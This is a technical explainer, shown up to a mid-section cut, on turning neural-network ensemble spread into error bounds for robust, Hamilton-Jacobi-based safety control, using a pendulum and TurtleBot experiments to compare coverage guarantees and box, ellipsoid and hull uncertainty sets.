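# From ensemble standard deviation to guaranteed error bounds in learning-based control

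## What the ensemble reports and what a robust controller needs

Learning-based control derives a controller, or the model behind it, from recorded data. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a machine's equations accurately enough, for instance because a robot carries a payload of unknown weight. They record how the machine responds to commands, fit a model to the recordings and use the model to design the controller. The model is always somewhat wrong. Where a mistake can cause a fall or a collision, engineers need a limit on the model's error. A popular way to get one is to train several neural networks on the same task and measure how far apart their predictions are.

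The ensemble's spread is easy to compute, but whether it bounds the error depends on what the controller's safety proof requires.

### A pendulum and five networks

A machine's state is the list of numbers that, together with the current command, determines what the machine does next. For a rigid pendulum on a motor the state has two components, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity θ̇, and the command is a torque u. The dynamics are the function f that turns state and command into the state's rate of change (or, in discrete time, into the next state). Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, use this pendulum as a test case. Its angular acceleration is

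$$\ddot\theta = \frac{\tfrac12 mgl\sin\theta - b\dot\theta - u}{ml^2/3}$$

with mass m, length l, friction coefficient b and gravity g. They then treat the equation as unknown and give the learner only samples: a state, a torque, and the rate of change that followed. A learned dynamics model is a neural network that takes the state and torque as input and outputs a predicted rate of change. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions come close to the samples, usually in average squared error.

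To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks with the same design on the same task. The networks differ because each starts from its own random weights and trains on the samples in its own random order. Some engineers also resample the data, training each network on N samples drawn with replacement from the original N. Such a draw contains about 63% of the distinct samples, or roughly 190 of the 300 in a pendulum dataset.

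Researchers had long combined neural networks into ensembles to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using them to measure uncertainty. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, applied the idea to models of a system's dynamics, and their method learned a simulated running task with about an eighth of the data that a strong model-free method needed. Ensembles remain in use, for example in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which puts one inside a safety filter, which overrides commands that would lead to failure. But Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, still describe reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks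 as a "non-trivial problem".

The early papers differ on whether to resample the training data for each ensemble member. Chua and colleagues did, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse and trained every member on all the data. Both used five members, which has remained the usual number. Chua and colleagues called five sufficient for their experiments, but those experiments measured how well the planner performed its tasks, not whether five members suffice to bound an error.

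Write f̂ₘ for the prediction of member m, for one output component, and M for the number of members. The mean prediction and the ensemble standard deviation are

$$\mu(x,u)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat f_m(x,u),\qquad \sigma(x,u)=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\hat f_m(x,u)-\mu(x,u)\big)^2}$$

The example is a frictionless pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, at rest with the motor off. The true accelerations below follow from the equation, and the members' predictions are made up for illustration. All values are in rad/s².

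| Angle from upright | Five members | μ | σ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 rad | 6.8, 7.1, 7.0, 7.3, 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.19 | 7.05 |
| 1.8 rad | 12.9, 13.1, 13.0, 13.2, 12.8 | 13.0 | 0.14 | 14.33 |

In the first row the squared deviations from 7.0 add up to 0.18. Dividing by five and taking the root gives 0.19. (Some software divides by M − 1 instead, which gives 0.21. With five members the choice changes every interval width by 12%, so anyone who copies a multiplier from a paper should check which σ it multiplied.)

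In the second row, the members' predictions are closer together but much further from the true value. This can happen because the definition of σ doesn't include the true value.

### Ignorance and noise

A prediction can be inaccurate for two reasons. The model may be wrong about f because it had too little data, or because the data came from a different region than the prediction. The system itself may also be random, for example because a draught pushes the pendulum or the motor's torque jitters. Uncertainty about f is called *epistemic*, and uncertainty from randomness is called *aleatoric*. Control engineers call randomness in the system process noise. More data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

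Disagreement between members is meant to show ignorance, because training forces them towards the same answers only where there are samples. Elsewhere, their different starting points should lead them to different answers. Chua and colleagues show this on a sine curve with a gap in the data, where the members agree near the samples and tend to disagree far from them. This disagreement isn't guaranteed, because nothing forces the members apart in the gap, and networks of one design trained on one dataset can easily extend a curve in the same wrong direction.

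To represent noise as well, each member can output two numbers, a predicted mean and a predicted noise standard deviation sₘ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine the members into one distribution, whose variance splits neatly:

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If every member in the first row of the table also predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.5 rad/s², the total variance is 0.25 + 0.036 = 0.286. Ten times more data might shrink the 0.036 to almost nothing, but the 0.25 would stay. Training constrains the noise outputs only at the samples. Chua and colleagues saw the predicted variance sometimes collapse to zero or explode at unfamiliar states, so they had to keep it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data.

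Mixing up the two kinds of uncertainty can produce intervals that are far too narrow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks without a noise output on a large dataset of songs and their release years, and built intervals from the members' spread alone. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the test observations contained 20%. By a rough conversion that treats the errors as Gaussian and in fixed proportion to σ, ±3σ intervals would have contained about 45%. This is good evidence that disagreement alone is a poor guide to where the next *observation* will fall. It is weaker evidence about ignorance of f, because release years vary widely around any prediction made from a song's sound, and members that all learn the same average can agree closely however large that variation is. An engineer reading a coverage figure therefore needs to know whether it counts noisy measurements or values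 of f.

### Planning against the worst error

A robust controller takes an uncertainty set, which contains the model errors the engineer specifies as possible at each state, and computes commands that keep the machine safe whichever of those errors occurs. It does not use probabilities.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal pose this as a game for the pendulum, which must stay within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. One player picks the torque. An imaginary opponent picks the model error at each instant, from anywhere in the uncertainty set D(x), and tries to bring the pendulum down. Let ℓ be the signed distance from the failure region, positive while the pendulum is safe, and let ξ(τ) be the state at time τ when the torque player uses u and the opponent uses d. The value of the game from a starting state x is

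$$V(x)=\inf_{d}\ \sup_{u}\ \min_{0\le\tau\le T}\ \ell(\xi(\tau))$$

which is the closest the pendulum comes to failure when both sides play their best. The states with V(x) > 0 form the robust safe set. A larger uncertainty set gives the opponent more options, so the robust safe set shrinks, and if the engineer declares too much possible it vanishes. There is a real cost to caution, which is why engineers want the set to be no larger than it has to be.

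The table shows the method working at 0.5 rad and failing at 1.8 rad. Suppose the engineer uses the box of Wang and colleagues, an interval of ±3σ around the mean, and, for simplicity, knows the effect of torque exactly (for this pendulum, each newton-metre changes the acceleration by 3 rad/s²). At 0.5 rad the worst acceleration in the box is 7.57 rad/s², so the controller applies 2.52 N·m to stop the pendulum from falling further, slightly more than the 2.35 N·m needed. At 1.8 rad the worst acceleration in the box is 13.42 rad/s², so the controller applies 4.47 N·m, but 4.78 N·m is needed. If the controller holds 4.47 N·m, the pendulum accelerates outwards and passes 0.6π rad in about 0.45 seconds, even though every step of the calculation was correct.

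The formal guarantee is also conditional. Wang and colleagues prove that the robust safe set lies inside the true safe set if the real model error lies in D(x) for every state x. When this condition fails, the lemma no longer applies, and it gives no limit on the damage that even a small violation could do. Schoellig and colleagues note more generally that stability guarantees hold only under the assumptions behind them. In learning-based control, the most important of these assumptions is the description of the model error.

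### Three grades of claim

Here z is a state and command together, η(z) is the half-width of the interval at z, and 𝒵 is the region where the machine operates. The claim that "the model is accurate to within η" can have three different strengths, and papers don't always make clear which one applies.

The weakest is **marginal coverage**:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(Z)-\mu(Z)|\le\eta(Z)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

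Here Z is random, and the probability averages over the draw of one new point and, in most methods, also over the draw of the data used to set η. The bound therefore need not hold at every state. With α = 0.05, it may fail at every state beyond 1.7 rad if such states make up less than 5% of the draws, and the pendulum is likely to be at those angles when control is going badly. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), which estimates a region of unsafe robot states, reports coverage that meets its target on average but fluctuates from one dataset to the next, so an engineer with only one dataset may get coverage below the target.

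Error bounds that hold only on average also become less useful over a long run. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a case with 1,000 time steps and two safety constraints, which gives the bound 2,000 chances to fail. Keeping the total risk below 2% by adding up the individual risks requires each check to fail with probability at most 0.00001. A calibration set of 2,000 samples cannot certify a probability below about 0.0005, which is fifty times too coarse, so the paper presents its coverage figures as a diagnostic and not as a certificate for the run. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) averages over time instead of over states. It aims for an error bound that holds at a long-run rate of at least 1 − α, which gives safety at the same long-run rate. This still allows occasional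 failures, so it offers little protection to a machine that a single crash could destroy.

A **uniform bound with high probability** moves the quantifier inside the probability:

$$\Pr\big[\,\forall z\in\mathcal Z:\ |f(z)-\mu(z)|\le\eta(z)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The randomness now comes from the noise in the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ over that noise, the bound holds everywhere in the region at once. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds of this kind for kernel methods, not for neural networks, and distinguishes them from pointwise bounds, which put the quantifier outside the probability: for all z, Pr[|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ η(z)] ≥ 1 − δ. The datasets for which a pointwise bound fails can be different at each z. If failures at 1,000 states were independent and each had probability 1%,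 the bound would hold at all of them with probability of only about 0.004%. Errors at neighbouring states are not independent, so the real probability is higher, but an engineer can't work out how much higher from the pointwise bound alone.

This is a large advantage for control because one event covers all states, so the risk does not grow with the number of steps. A run of ten million steps has the same δ as a run of ten. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses this approach in its safety proof, where every intermediate result holds with the same probability 1 − δ because all of them rest on a single joint error bound. An engineer who sets η = kσ and assumes the bound holds, instead of proving it, is making what the literature on learned dynamics calls the calibrated-model assumption.

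The strongest grade, a **deterministic uniform bound**, drops the probability:

$$\forall z\in\mathcal Z:\ |f(z)-\mu(z)|\le\eta(z)$$

Proving such bounds requires a known hard limit on the noise and assumptions about how complicated f can be. Teutsch and colleagues note that the bounds tend to be overly conservative because they must allow for the worst noise at every sample.

Wang and colleagues state their lemma's premise in this deterministic form. If a high-probability uniform bound replaces it, the robust safe set is truly safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Marginal coverage at any percentage is not enough, because the proof lets the opponent choose the error at every state the pendulum visits, and a single uncovered state along the way may be enough to make it fall. A wide interval does not by itself guarantee coverage at every state. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built an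 uncertainty set with 95% marginal coverage from 5,000 calibration samples. With the model trained on 300 samples, this uncertainty set was so wide that the robust safe set was empty, but the uncertainty set still did not satisfy the lemma's premise.

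## Building the box from the standard deviation

Wang and colleagues designed their box for machines on which commands act linearly. Engineers call such systems *control-affine* and write their dynamics as

$$f(x,u)=f_1(x)+f_2(x)\,u$$

The drift f₁ is the rate of change with the motor off, and the gain f₂ is the amount each unit of command adds to that rate. For the frictionless pendulum of 1 kg and 1 m, the drift of the angular velocity is 14.7 sin θ and its gain is −3. Many practical machines have this form, but a propeller commanded by its speed doesn't, because its thrust grows with the square of the speed.

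### From five networks to a set of intervals

Each ensemble member has two sub-networks, one for the drift and one for the gain, and predicts the total rate of change as f̂₁,ₘ(x) + f̂₂,ₘ(x)u. The training samples contain only this total, so the drift and the gain don't have to be measured separately. If the samples include different torques at similar states, fitting the total also determines the two parts, at least roughly. For the pendulum, Wang and colleagues trained five members, with three hidden layers of 256 units each.

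Averaging over the members gives a mean drift μ₁(x) and a mean gain μ₂(x). Let σ₁ᵢ be the standard deviation of the members' predictions for component i of the drift, and σ₂ᵢⱼ the standard deviation for the effect of command j on component i. The box then has one interval for each of these numbers:

$$\mathcal D_1(x)=\prod_i\big[-k\sigma_{1i}(x),\,k\sigma_{1i}(x)\big],\qquad \mathcal D_2(x)=\prod_{i,j}\big[-k\sigma_{2ij}(x),\,k\sigma_{2ij}(x)\big]$$

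The pendulum has two state components and one command, which makes four intervals. Wang and colleagues allow different multipliers for drift and gain but use 3 for both in all their experiments, without deriving the value. They describe the multipliers as tunable parameters.

For the pendulum at 0.5 rad, the five made-up members gave a mean drift of 7.0 rad/s² with a σ of 0.19. Suppose the same members' gain estimates, in the order of the earlier table, are −2.90, −3.05, −3.00, −3.10 and −2.95, which gives a σ of 0.07. With k = 3, the box covers drifts of 7.0 ± 0.57 and gains of −3.0 ± 0.21. In the worst case, a drift of 7.57 and a gain of −2.79, holding the pendulum takes 7.57/2.79 = 2.71 N·m. With the same drift and a gain known to be exactly −3.0, it takes 2.52 N·m.

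For a single command, the box allows a total error in component i of up to

$$k\,\big(\sigma_{1i}(x)+\sigma_{2i}(x)\,|u|\big)$$

so the allowance grows with the command. At 2.71 N·m it is ±1.14 rad/s², twice what it was with the motor off. Earlier safety methods based on Gaussian processes (a statistical model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for an unknown function) mostly let the allowance depend on the state only.

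Treating drift and gain separately can give a wider interval than taking σ from the complete predictions. In the example, members with a higher drift also have a stronger gain. At a torque of 2.71 N·m these deviations almost cancel, and three standard deviations of the complete predictions come to only ±0.14 rad/s². At the same torque in the opposite direction the deviations add up, and three standard deviations come to ±1.14 rad/s². The box allows for ±1.14 rad/s² in both cases. It is never narrower than the interval from the complete predictions, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations.

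Whether the extra width is wasted depends on why the members agree. If the training data contain many torques near 2.71 N·m, they may determine the total but not its parts, and ±0.14 could be reasonable. With only five networks, the cancellation could also be due to chance.

### The game between controller and model error

Wang and colleagues use *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* to compute the value of the game against the imaginary opponent, working backwards from the end of the time horizon T.

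Let V(x,t) be the value when the game starts from state x at time t. At time T there is nothing left to play, so V(x,T) is simply the current distance to failure ℓ(x). For a short time step Δ before that,

$$V(x,t-\Delta)\approx\min\big\{\ell(x),\ V(x,t)+\Delta\cdot H(x,t)\big\}$$

Here H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which the value changes as the machine moves and both players do their best. The minimum with ℓ(x) is there because the smallest distance over the whole run can't be larger than the distance now. As Δ shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation with a constraint, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

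$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H,\ \ \ell(x)-V(x,t)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x)$$

To find H, let p = ∇V(x,t) be the gradient of the value, which points towards safer states. A machine moving with velocity ẋ changes its value at the rate p·ẋ. The controller wants this rate to be high and the opponent wants it to be low, so

$$H=\max_{u}\ \min_{d_1\in\mathcal D_1(x),\ d_2\in\mathcal D_2(x)}\ p\cdot\big[\mu_1+d_1+(\mu_2+d_2)\,u\big]$$

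The opponent may react to the current command but can't foresee later ones.

A solver stores V on a grid of states and needs H at every grid point and every time step. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, used a grid of 191 × 50 × 101 points, nearly a million, for an aircraft model with only three state components. Running an iterative optimiser at each point would be slow, so a formula for the inner minimum would save a lot of computation.

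For a box it does. The model error enters the expression linearly and each component can move independently of the others, so the opponent pushes every component to one end of its interval. The sign of pᵢ determines which end. This lowers the rate by k Σᵢ|pᵢ|σ₁ᵢ for the drift. The errors in the gain are multiplied by the command, so there the worst end also depends on the command's sign. If each command has its own range and that range includes zero, the result is

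$$H=p\cdot\mu_1-k\sum_i|p_i|\sigma_{1i}+\sum_j\max_{u_j}\Big\{u_j\,(p\cdot\mu_{2j})-k\,|u_j|\sum_i|p_i|\sigma_{2ij}\Big\}$$

where μ₂ⱼ is the mean effect of command j on all state components. The expression in braces consists of two straight lines that meet at uⱼ = 0, so its maximum lies at one end of the command's range or at zero. The controller therefore compares two numbers for each command: the mean effect |p·μ₂ⱼ| and the doubt about it, kΣᵢ|pᵢ|σ₂ᵢⱼ. If the mean effect is larger, it applies the full command in the helpful direction. Otherwise it leaves that command at zero.

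The controller acts only when the same direction helps for every gain in the box. A pendulum gain of −3.0 ± 0.21 is negative across the whole interval, so the direction is clear. If σ for the gain were above 1, the ±3σ interval would include positive gains, and the computed controller would switch the motor off in states where only the angular velocity matters.

### The lemma and its premise

Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues connects this calculation to the real machine. Let δ₁(x) = f₁(x) − μ₁(x) and δ₂(x) = f₂(x) − μ₂(x) be the real errors in drift and gain. Let ℛ* be the largest robust safe set, 𝒮* the largest set of states from which a controller that knew the true dynamics could avoid failure, and 𝒳 the set of all states. The lemma is

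$$\text{if}\quad\delta_1(x)\in\mathcal D_1(x)\ \text{ and }\ \delta_2(x)\in\mathcal D_2(x)\ \text{ for all }x\in\mathcal X,\quad\text{then}\quad\mathcal R^*\subseteq\mathcal S^*$$

If the real error lies in the box at every state, it is one of the opponent's choices. The opponent picks the worst choice available, so the controller does at least as well against the real error as V predicts.

This argument uses no property of neural networks, σ or the number 3. Wang and colleagues point out that any other way of constructing 𝒟₁ and 𝒟₂ would work equally well. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the premise, which the ensemble does not prove. Wang and colleagues call the ensemble's spread a "heuristic measure" of model uncertainty. They also assume deterministic dynamics, which rules out process noise.

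The premise is hard to check in practice because it concerns the errors in drift and gain separately, while a recorded sample gives only the total error δ₁ + δ₂u at the applied torque u. Both δ₁ and δ₂ can lie outside their intervals while their contributions cancel at that torque. Testing the premise therefore requires samples with several different torques at nearly the same state.

Choi and colleagues base their premise on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the dynamics change from one state to another, rather than on agreement between networks. They train no model. They put a box or ball around each recorded velocity and let it grow with the distance from the recorded state, at a rate set by the constant. If the constant is valid, the real velocity lies in that box or ball, and the computed safe set lies inside the true one. In a simulation of a tiltrotor aircraft, 20 rounds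 of flying and recomputing recovered 51.6% of the true safe set's volume. They estimated the constants for that simulation from flight data, so this premise also needed evidence, but an engineer can at least state what it means for the aircraft.

The lemma's premise is stronger than safety requires. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) analysed the same kind of game with an unlimited time horizon, where V depends only on the state. They proved that if the real error lies in the box at all states where V equals some chosen number α ≥ 0, the safe controller keeps the machine among the states with V(x) ≥ α forever. Errors outside the box at states with V(x) > α don't affect this guarantee, because trajectories are continuous. To get out, the machine would have to cross the surface V(x) = α, where the box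 is correct and the safe controller can stop the value from falling.

Their proof assumes that the model error doesn't depend on the command, although they say the proof adapts easily to errors that do. The weaker premise is still hard for an engineer to verify, because a surface contains infinitely many states. It is more useful for interpreting experiments, since it means a controller can be safe even if its box is wrong in many places.

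### The pendulum and the TurtleBot

On the simulated pendulum, Wang and colleagues could check each computed safe set against the true one. With 300 training samples, the alternatives gave the following results.

| What the opponent may choose | Resulting safe set |
|---|---|
| Errors in the ±3σ box | Inside the true safe set |
| No error (mean model only) | Partly outside the true safe set |
| Errors in the ±3σ box, with the gain error always counted at full torque | Smaller than with the full game |
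| Errors in a constant-width set with 95% marginal coverage | Empty |

Wang and colleagues calibrated the constant-width set on 5,000 held-out samples using conformal prediction. They blame the empty result on the constant width, since errors in badly modelled regions widen the set everywhere. That criticism is fair, but the comparison is a bit lopsided, because an engineer with 5,300 samples would hardly train on only 300 of them.

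The third row of the table simplifies the game so that the controller and the opponent no longer interact. From the formula for H, if the torque range is symmetric about zero, both versions give the same H wherever the controller uses full torque. They differ only where the box leaves open which direction of torque helps. There, the controller can escape the gain error by switching the motor off in the full game, but not in the simplified one. Across all the dataset sizes that Wang and colleagues tried, the full game recovered more of the true safe set than either the simplified game or the constant-width set.

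The ±3σ safe set lay inside the true one, but this is only weak evidence that the box contained the true dynamics. Wang and colleagues compared safe sets and didn't count the states at which the real error lay in the box, and a box can fail at many states without affecting the comparison. Suppose the motor can deliver at most 4 N·m, enough to offset 12 rad/s². At 1.8 rad the made-up ensemble from the earlier example predicts an acceleration of at most 13.42 rad/s² where the true value is 14.33, so its box fails. The pendulum falls from there both according to the box and in reality, so both safe sets exclude the state and the comparison doesn't reveal the failure. It also wouldn't reveal an error on the harmless side, where the real pendulum is easier to hold than the box allows.

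The experiment could have refuted coverage but couldn't confirm it. By the lemma, a safe set that extended outside the true one would have meant that the box had failed somewhere (numerical error aside). The experiment also tested a machine with only two state components, which 300 samples can cover fairly densely.

The second experiment used a real TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, which carried a payload and had to stay inside a rectangular area. It drove at constant forward speed, and the command controlled its turning rate. The four state variables were its two position coordinates, heading and angular velocity. Wang and colleagues recorded roughly 12,000 samples from 120 drives of about five seconds each with random commands, and trained five somewhat larger networks on them.

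They first drove the robot with the controller computed from the mean model, starting from two states in that model's safe set, and it left the area. When they started it from two nearby states in the box's safe set and used the controller computed with the box, it stayed inside. In another test, they used the safe sets to override a simple controller that drove straight ahead. The robot left the area when the safe set came from a standard hand-written car model, but stayed well inside when it came from the learned model and its box.

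I think these drives are weak evidence about coverage. Nobody knows the real robot's true safe set, so we can't compare the computed set with it. The box-based controller had three successful runs, but even if those had started from randomly drawn states, they would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. The test against the hand-written model also changed both the model and the safety margin, so we can't tell which change kept the robot inside.

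Wang and colleagues name two limitations. The method scales badly because each additional state component multiplies the number of grid points. At 100 points per axis, the TurtleBot's four components need 100 million points, and six would need a trillion. They suggest replacing the grid with a neural network that approximates V, but this would add an approximation that the lemma doesn't account for. They also concede that their intervals might not accurately reflect the actual errors. This second limitation concerns the lemma's premise, so it affects the guarantee.

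### Box, ellipsoid or hull

The set of errors a robust controller needs doesn't have to be a box. *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) names boxes and ellipsoids as the common choices, since robust problems with either are known to be tractable. A third possibility is the convex hull of the members' predictions, which contains the predictions and all their weighted averages. The three shapes differ in how they treat correlation, meaning whether an error in one component tends to come with an error in another.

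| Set | Largest loss in direction p | Assumption about correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Box | $k\sum_i \lvert p_i\rvert\sigma_i$ | None; all combinations of component errors are possible |
| Ellipsoid | $\beta\sqrt{p^{\top}\Sigma p}$ | The covariance matrix Σ is correct |
| Hull of members | $\max_m\, p\cdot(\mu-\hat f_m)$ | The true dynamics are a weighted average of the members |

β scales the ellipsoid as k scales the box. With β = k, the ellipsoid fits inside the box and is never more cautious, but it covers less, so a fair comparison must fix the coverage. For example, two components may have σ = 1 and jointly Gaussian errors, with each set sized to contain both errors at least 95% of the time. The box then needs half-widths of 2.24, whatever the correlation, and the ellipsoid needs β = 2.45. If safety depends on the sum of the two errors, the controller must allow for the following amounts.

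| Correlation | Box | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 4.47 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 4.47 | 3.46 |
| 0.9 | 4.47 | 4.77 |

The ellipsoid is far less conservative than the box when errors tend to cancel. It is slightly more conservative when safety depends on only one component (2.45 against 2.24) or when errors reinforce each other. Boxes are commonly described as the conservative choice, which is true for volume and for most directions, but not for every direction that might matter for control.

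Fisac and colleagues chose the box for their Gaussian-process model. They treat the components as independent and pick the multiplier so that the intervals jointly contain the error with a chosen probability at any one state. In a footnote they describe the result as the smallest box around the confidence ellipsoid, and they note that a model of all components together would be less conservative but heavier to compute. (The description is slightly off. For two components at 95%, a box around the ellipsoid would need half-widths of 2.45, and their formula gives 2.24.)

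Evidence from other fields favours ellipsoids over boxes when a good covariance is available. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, compared the two shapes on predicted energies and forces in materials. At a given coverage, the ellipsoids often had the smaller volume, partly because errors in related predictions cancel, so a predicted difference between two energies is often more accurate than either energy. Their covariances came from a Gaussian process that models correlation explicitly. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, also call products of separate intervals overly conservative, but note that ellipsoids assume a symmetry that real errors may not have.

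Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, brought the ellipsoid into the Hamilton-Jacobi game. They assume that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions, such as sin θ and u, with unknown weights. Starting from a Gaussian prior, the data give a mean and a covariance for the weights. They replace the Hamiltonian by

$$\hat H=\max_u\big\{\text{mean of }p\cdot f(x,u)-\beta\cdot\text{standard deviation of }p\cdot f(x,u)\big\}$$

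The standard deviation is computed for the complete expression, so errors in drift and gain may cancel, as they did in the pendulum example at 2.71 N·m. Under the method's assumptions, the computed safe set lies inside the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The method requires more computation because the commands can no longer be chosen independently, and the solver must solve a small optimisation problem, a second-order cone program, at every grid point. For a system with two state components, a graphics processor solved 22,801 such problems at a time in one batch.

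In that experiment, the computed safe sets lay inside the true ones, while a version without the uncertainty term labelled some unsafe states as safe. The theorem already guaranteed the first result, because Liu and colleagues used true weights that lay inside the confidence ellipsoid. The experiment illustrates how much of the safe set remains, but it does not test how often the ellipsoid contains the true weights. Their second example, a lunar lander, shows how β grows with the number of weights. They count 72 weights and get β = 9.37, although only three physical quantities are unknown. An ellipsoid over those three would need β = 2.50 for the same 90% confidence.

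An ensemble of five networks can't supply a comparable covariance. The deviations of five members from their mean span at most four directions, so an ellipsoid built from their covariance has zero width in all other directions. The TurtleBot model has eight components, four for drift and four for gain, so the ellipsoid would allow no model error in at least four independent combinations of them. An engineer can pad the covariance matrix to avoid this, but has to guess how much padding to add. The box uses only the eight separate standard deviations and has positive width in every component where the members disagree.

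Ellipsoids have an advantage for planning several steps ahead, because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid but generally tilts and skews a box. One can build the box first and then enclose it in an ellipsoid. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this with an ellipsoid whose semi-axes are the box's half-widths multiplied by the square root of the number of components. With two components, the ellipsoid has 1.6 times the area of the box, and with four it has 4.9 times the volume.

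The hull of the members is usually the smallest of the three sets. None of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, so the hull always lies inside the ±2σ box and well inside the ±3σ box. The hull also keeps every correlation between the members' errors, including those between drift and gain. It is easy to compute with because its worst point in any direction is always a corner, and each corner is one of the members.

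Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, similarly use the members separately. Their controller plans ahead with each member and accepts a command only if the plan satisfies the safety constraints under every member. They surround each member's predicted path with a tube of ellipsoids, sized by that member's own noise estimate, so the set is somewhat larger than the predictions alone. The controller violated constraints significantly less often than comparable learning methods, but eliminated violations only when they added a rough hand-written model of the system.

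The hull is too small to contain the true value reliably. Even if the true value behaves like a sixth member drawn in the same way as the other five, it lies between the smallest and largest predictions of a single component only two times in three. For the TurtleBot's eight numbers, the hull of five points has no volume and can contain the true dynamics only if they lie exactly on a four-dimensional slice. I think the box is therefore the most defensible shape for a small ensemble. It has more volume, but it doesn't require estimating correlations from five networks. The choice of shape can't make up for a σ that is too small, though. At 1.8 rad only the acceleration is in question, so all three shapes reduce to an interval, and the true value lies more than nine standard deviations from the mean.

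## Limits on inputs, states and noise

A box that contains the true drift and gain at every state doesn't by itself limit the total error, because the command multiplies the error in the gain. The engineer also has to limit the commands, or *inputs*, specify the states where the box is meant to hold, and set a bound on any process noise.

### The largest command

Let ūⱼ be the largest magnitude that command j can take. The total error in component i then has the half-width

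$$\eta_i(x)=k\,\sigma_{1i}(x)+\sum_j k\,\sigma_{2ij}(x)\,\bar u_j$$

Without a limit on the command, no finite number bounds the total error. Suppose there is one command, σ is 0.02 for the drift and 0.05 for the gain, and k = 3. The drift contributes 0.06 to the half-width, and each unit of command contributes 0.15. If the command never exceeds 2, the half-width is 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36. If it can reach 10, the half-width is 0.06 + 1.50 = 1.56.

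Wang and colleagues assume that the set of allowed commands is a box containing zero. Each command therefore has its own range, so the solver can choose the commands one at a time. Two motors that share a battery may not meet this assumption, for example if their commands must satisfy |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 10. The engineer can then use a smaller box inside this limit, such as ±5 for each motor. A box of ±10 would be unsafe, because the computed controller could rely on commands that the machine can't carry out.

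The command range has to include zero because the gain error disappears only at zero. A fan that must keep turning might accept only commands from 4 to 6, and in the example its total half-width is never below 0.66. Measuring commands from 5 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the new drift includes five units of the old gain, which raises its half-width from 0.06 to 0.81.

### When the sign of the gain is unknown

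Suppose the ensemble's mean gain in the same example is 0.12. With a half-width of 0.15, the box contains gains from −0.03 to 0.27, so a positive command might raise this component or lower it. If safety depends on raising it, the controller's best worst-case result is

$$\max_u\,\big(0.12\,u-0.15\,|u|\big)=0\quad\text{at }u=0$$

A command of +1 could lower the rate of change by 0.03, and a command of −1 could lower it by 0.27. The controller therefore issues no command, and the machine follows its drift, whether or not that is safe.

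Tightening the limit on the command doesn't help, because the estimated effect and its uncertainty shrink in proportion. Lowering the multiplier k changes the result once k is below 0.12/0.05 = 2.4, where the error bound rules out the opposite sign. The controller therefore applies the full command at k = 2.3 and none at k = 2.5. However, an engineer who lowers k just to make the controller act has no new evidence about the sign.

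Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) derive the same comparison in a different way in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*. Their controller uses a *control barrier function*, a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set. The command must keep this function from falling too fast. They prove that a suitable command exists if, in some direction, the estimated effect of the command grows faster than the uncertainty about it. For a single command, this condition holds when the estimated gain exceeds its half-width.

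Their proof picks a command that is "large enough", but a real motor may not be able to deliver it. If the gain is 0.20 ± 0.15, each unit of command guarantees an effect of only 0.05. A guaranteed effect of 0.3 then takes a command of 6, which is possible if the limit is 10 but not if it is 2. Their confidence bound also applies only to a bounded set of commands, so the command in the proof has to be in that set too.

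Uncertainty about the gain's sign does less harm if the uncertainty set links drift and gain. In *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020) keep all pairs of drift and gain errors that fit the data. They prove that, with unlimited commands, there is no working command if and only if one of these pairs combines a command that has no effect with a drift that is unsafe on its own. The data may rule out that combination even if they allow a zero gain with a harmless drift. A box can't make this distinction, because it combines every gain with every drift.

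### One fixed bound for all commands

Some methods avoid the product of error and command by using the half-width for the largest command everywhere. The two approaches give the following half-widths in the example with a limit of 10.

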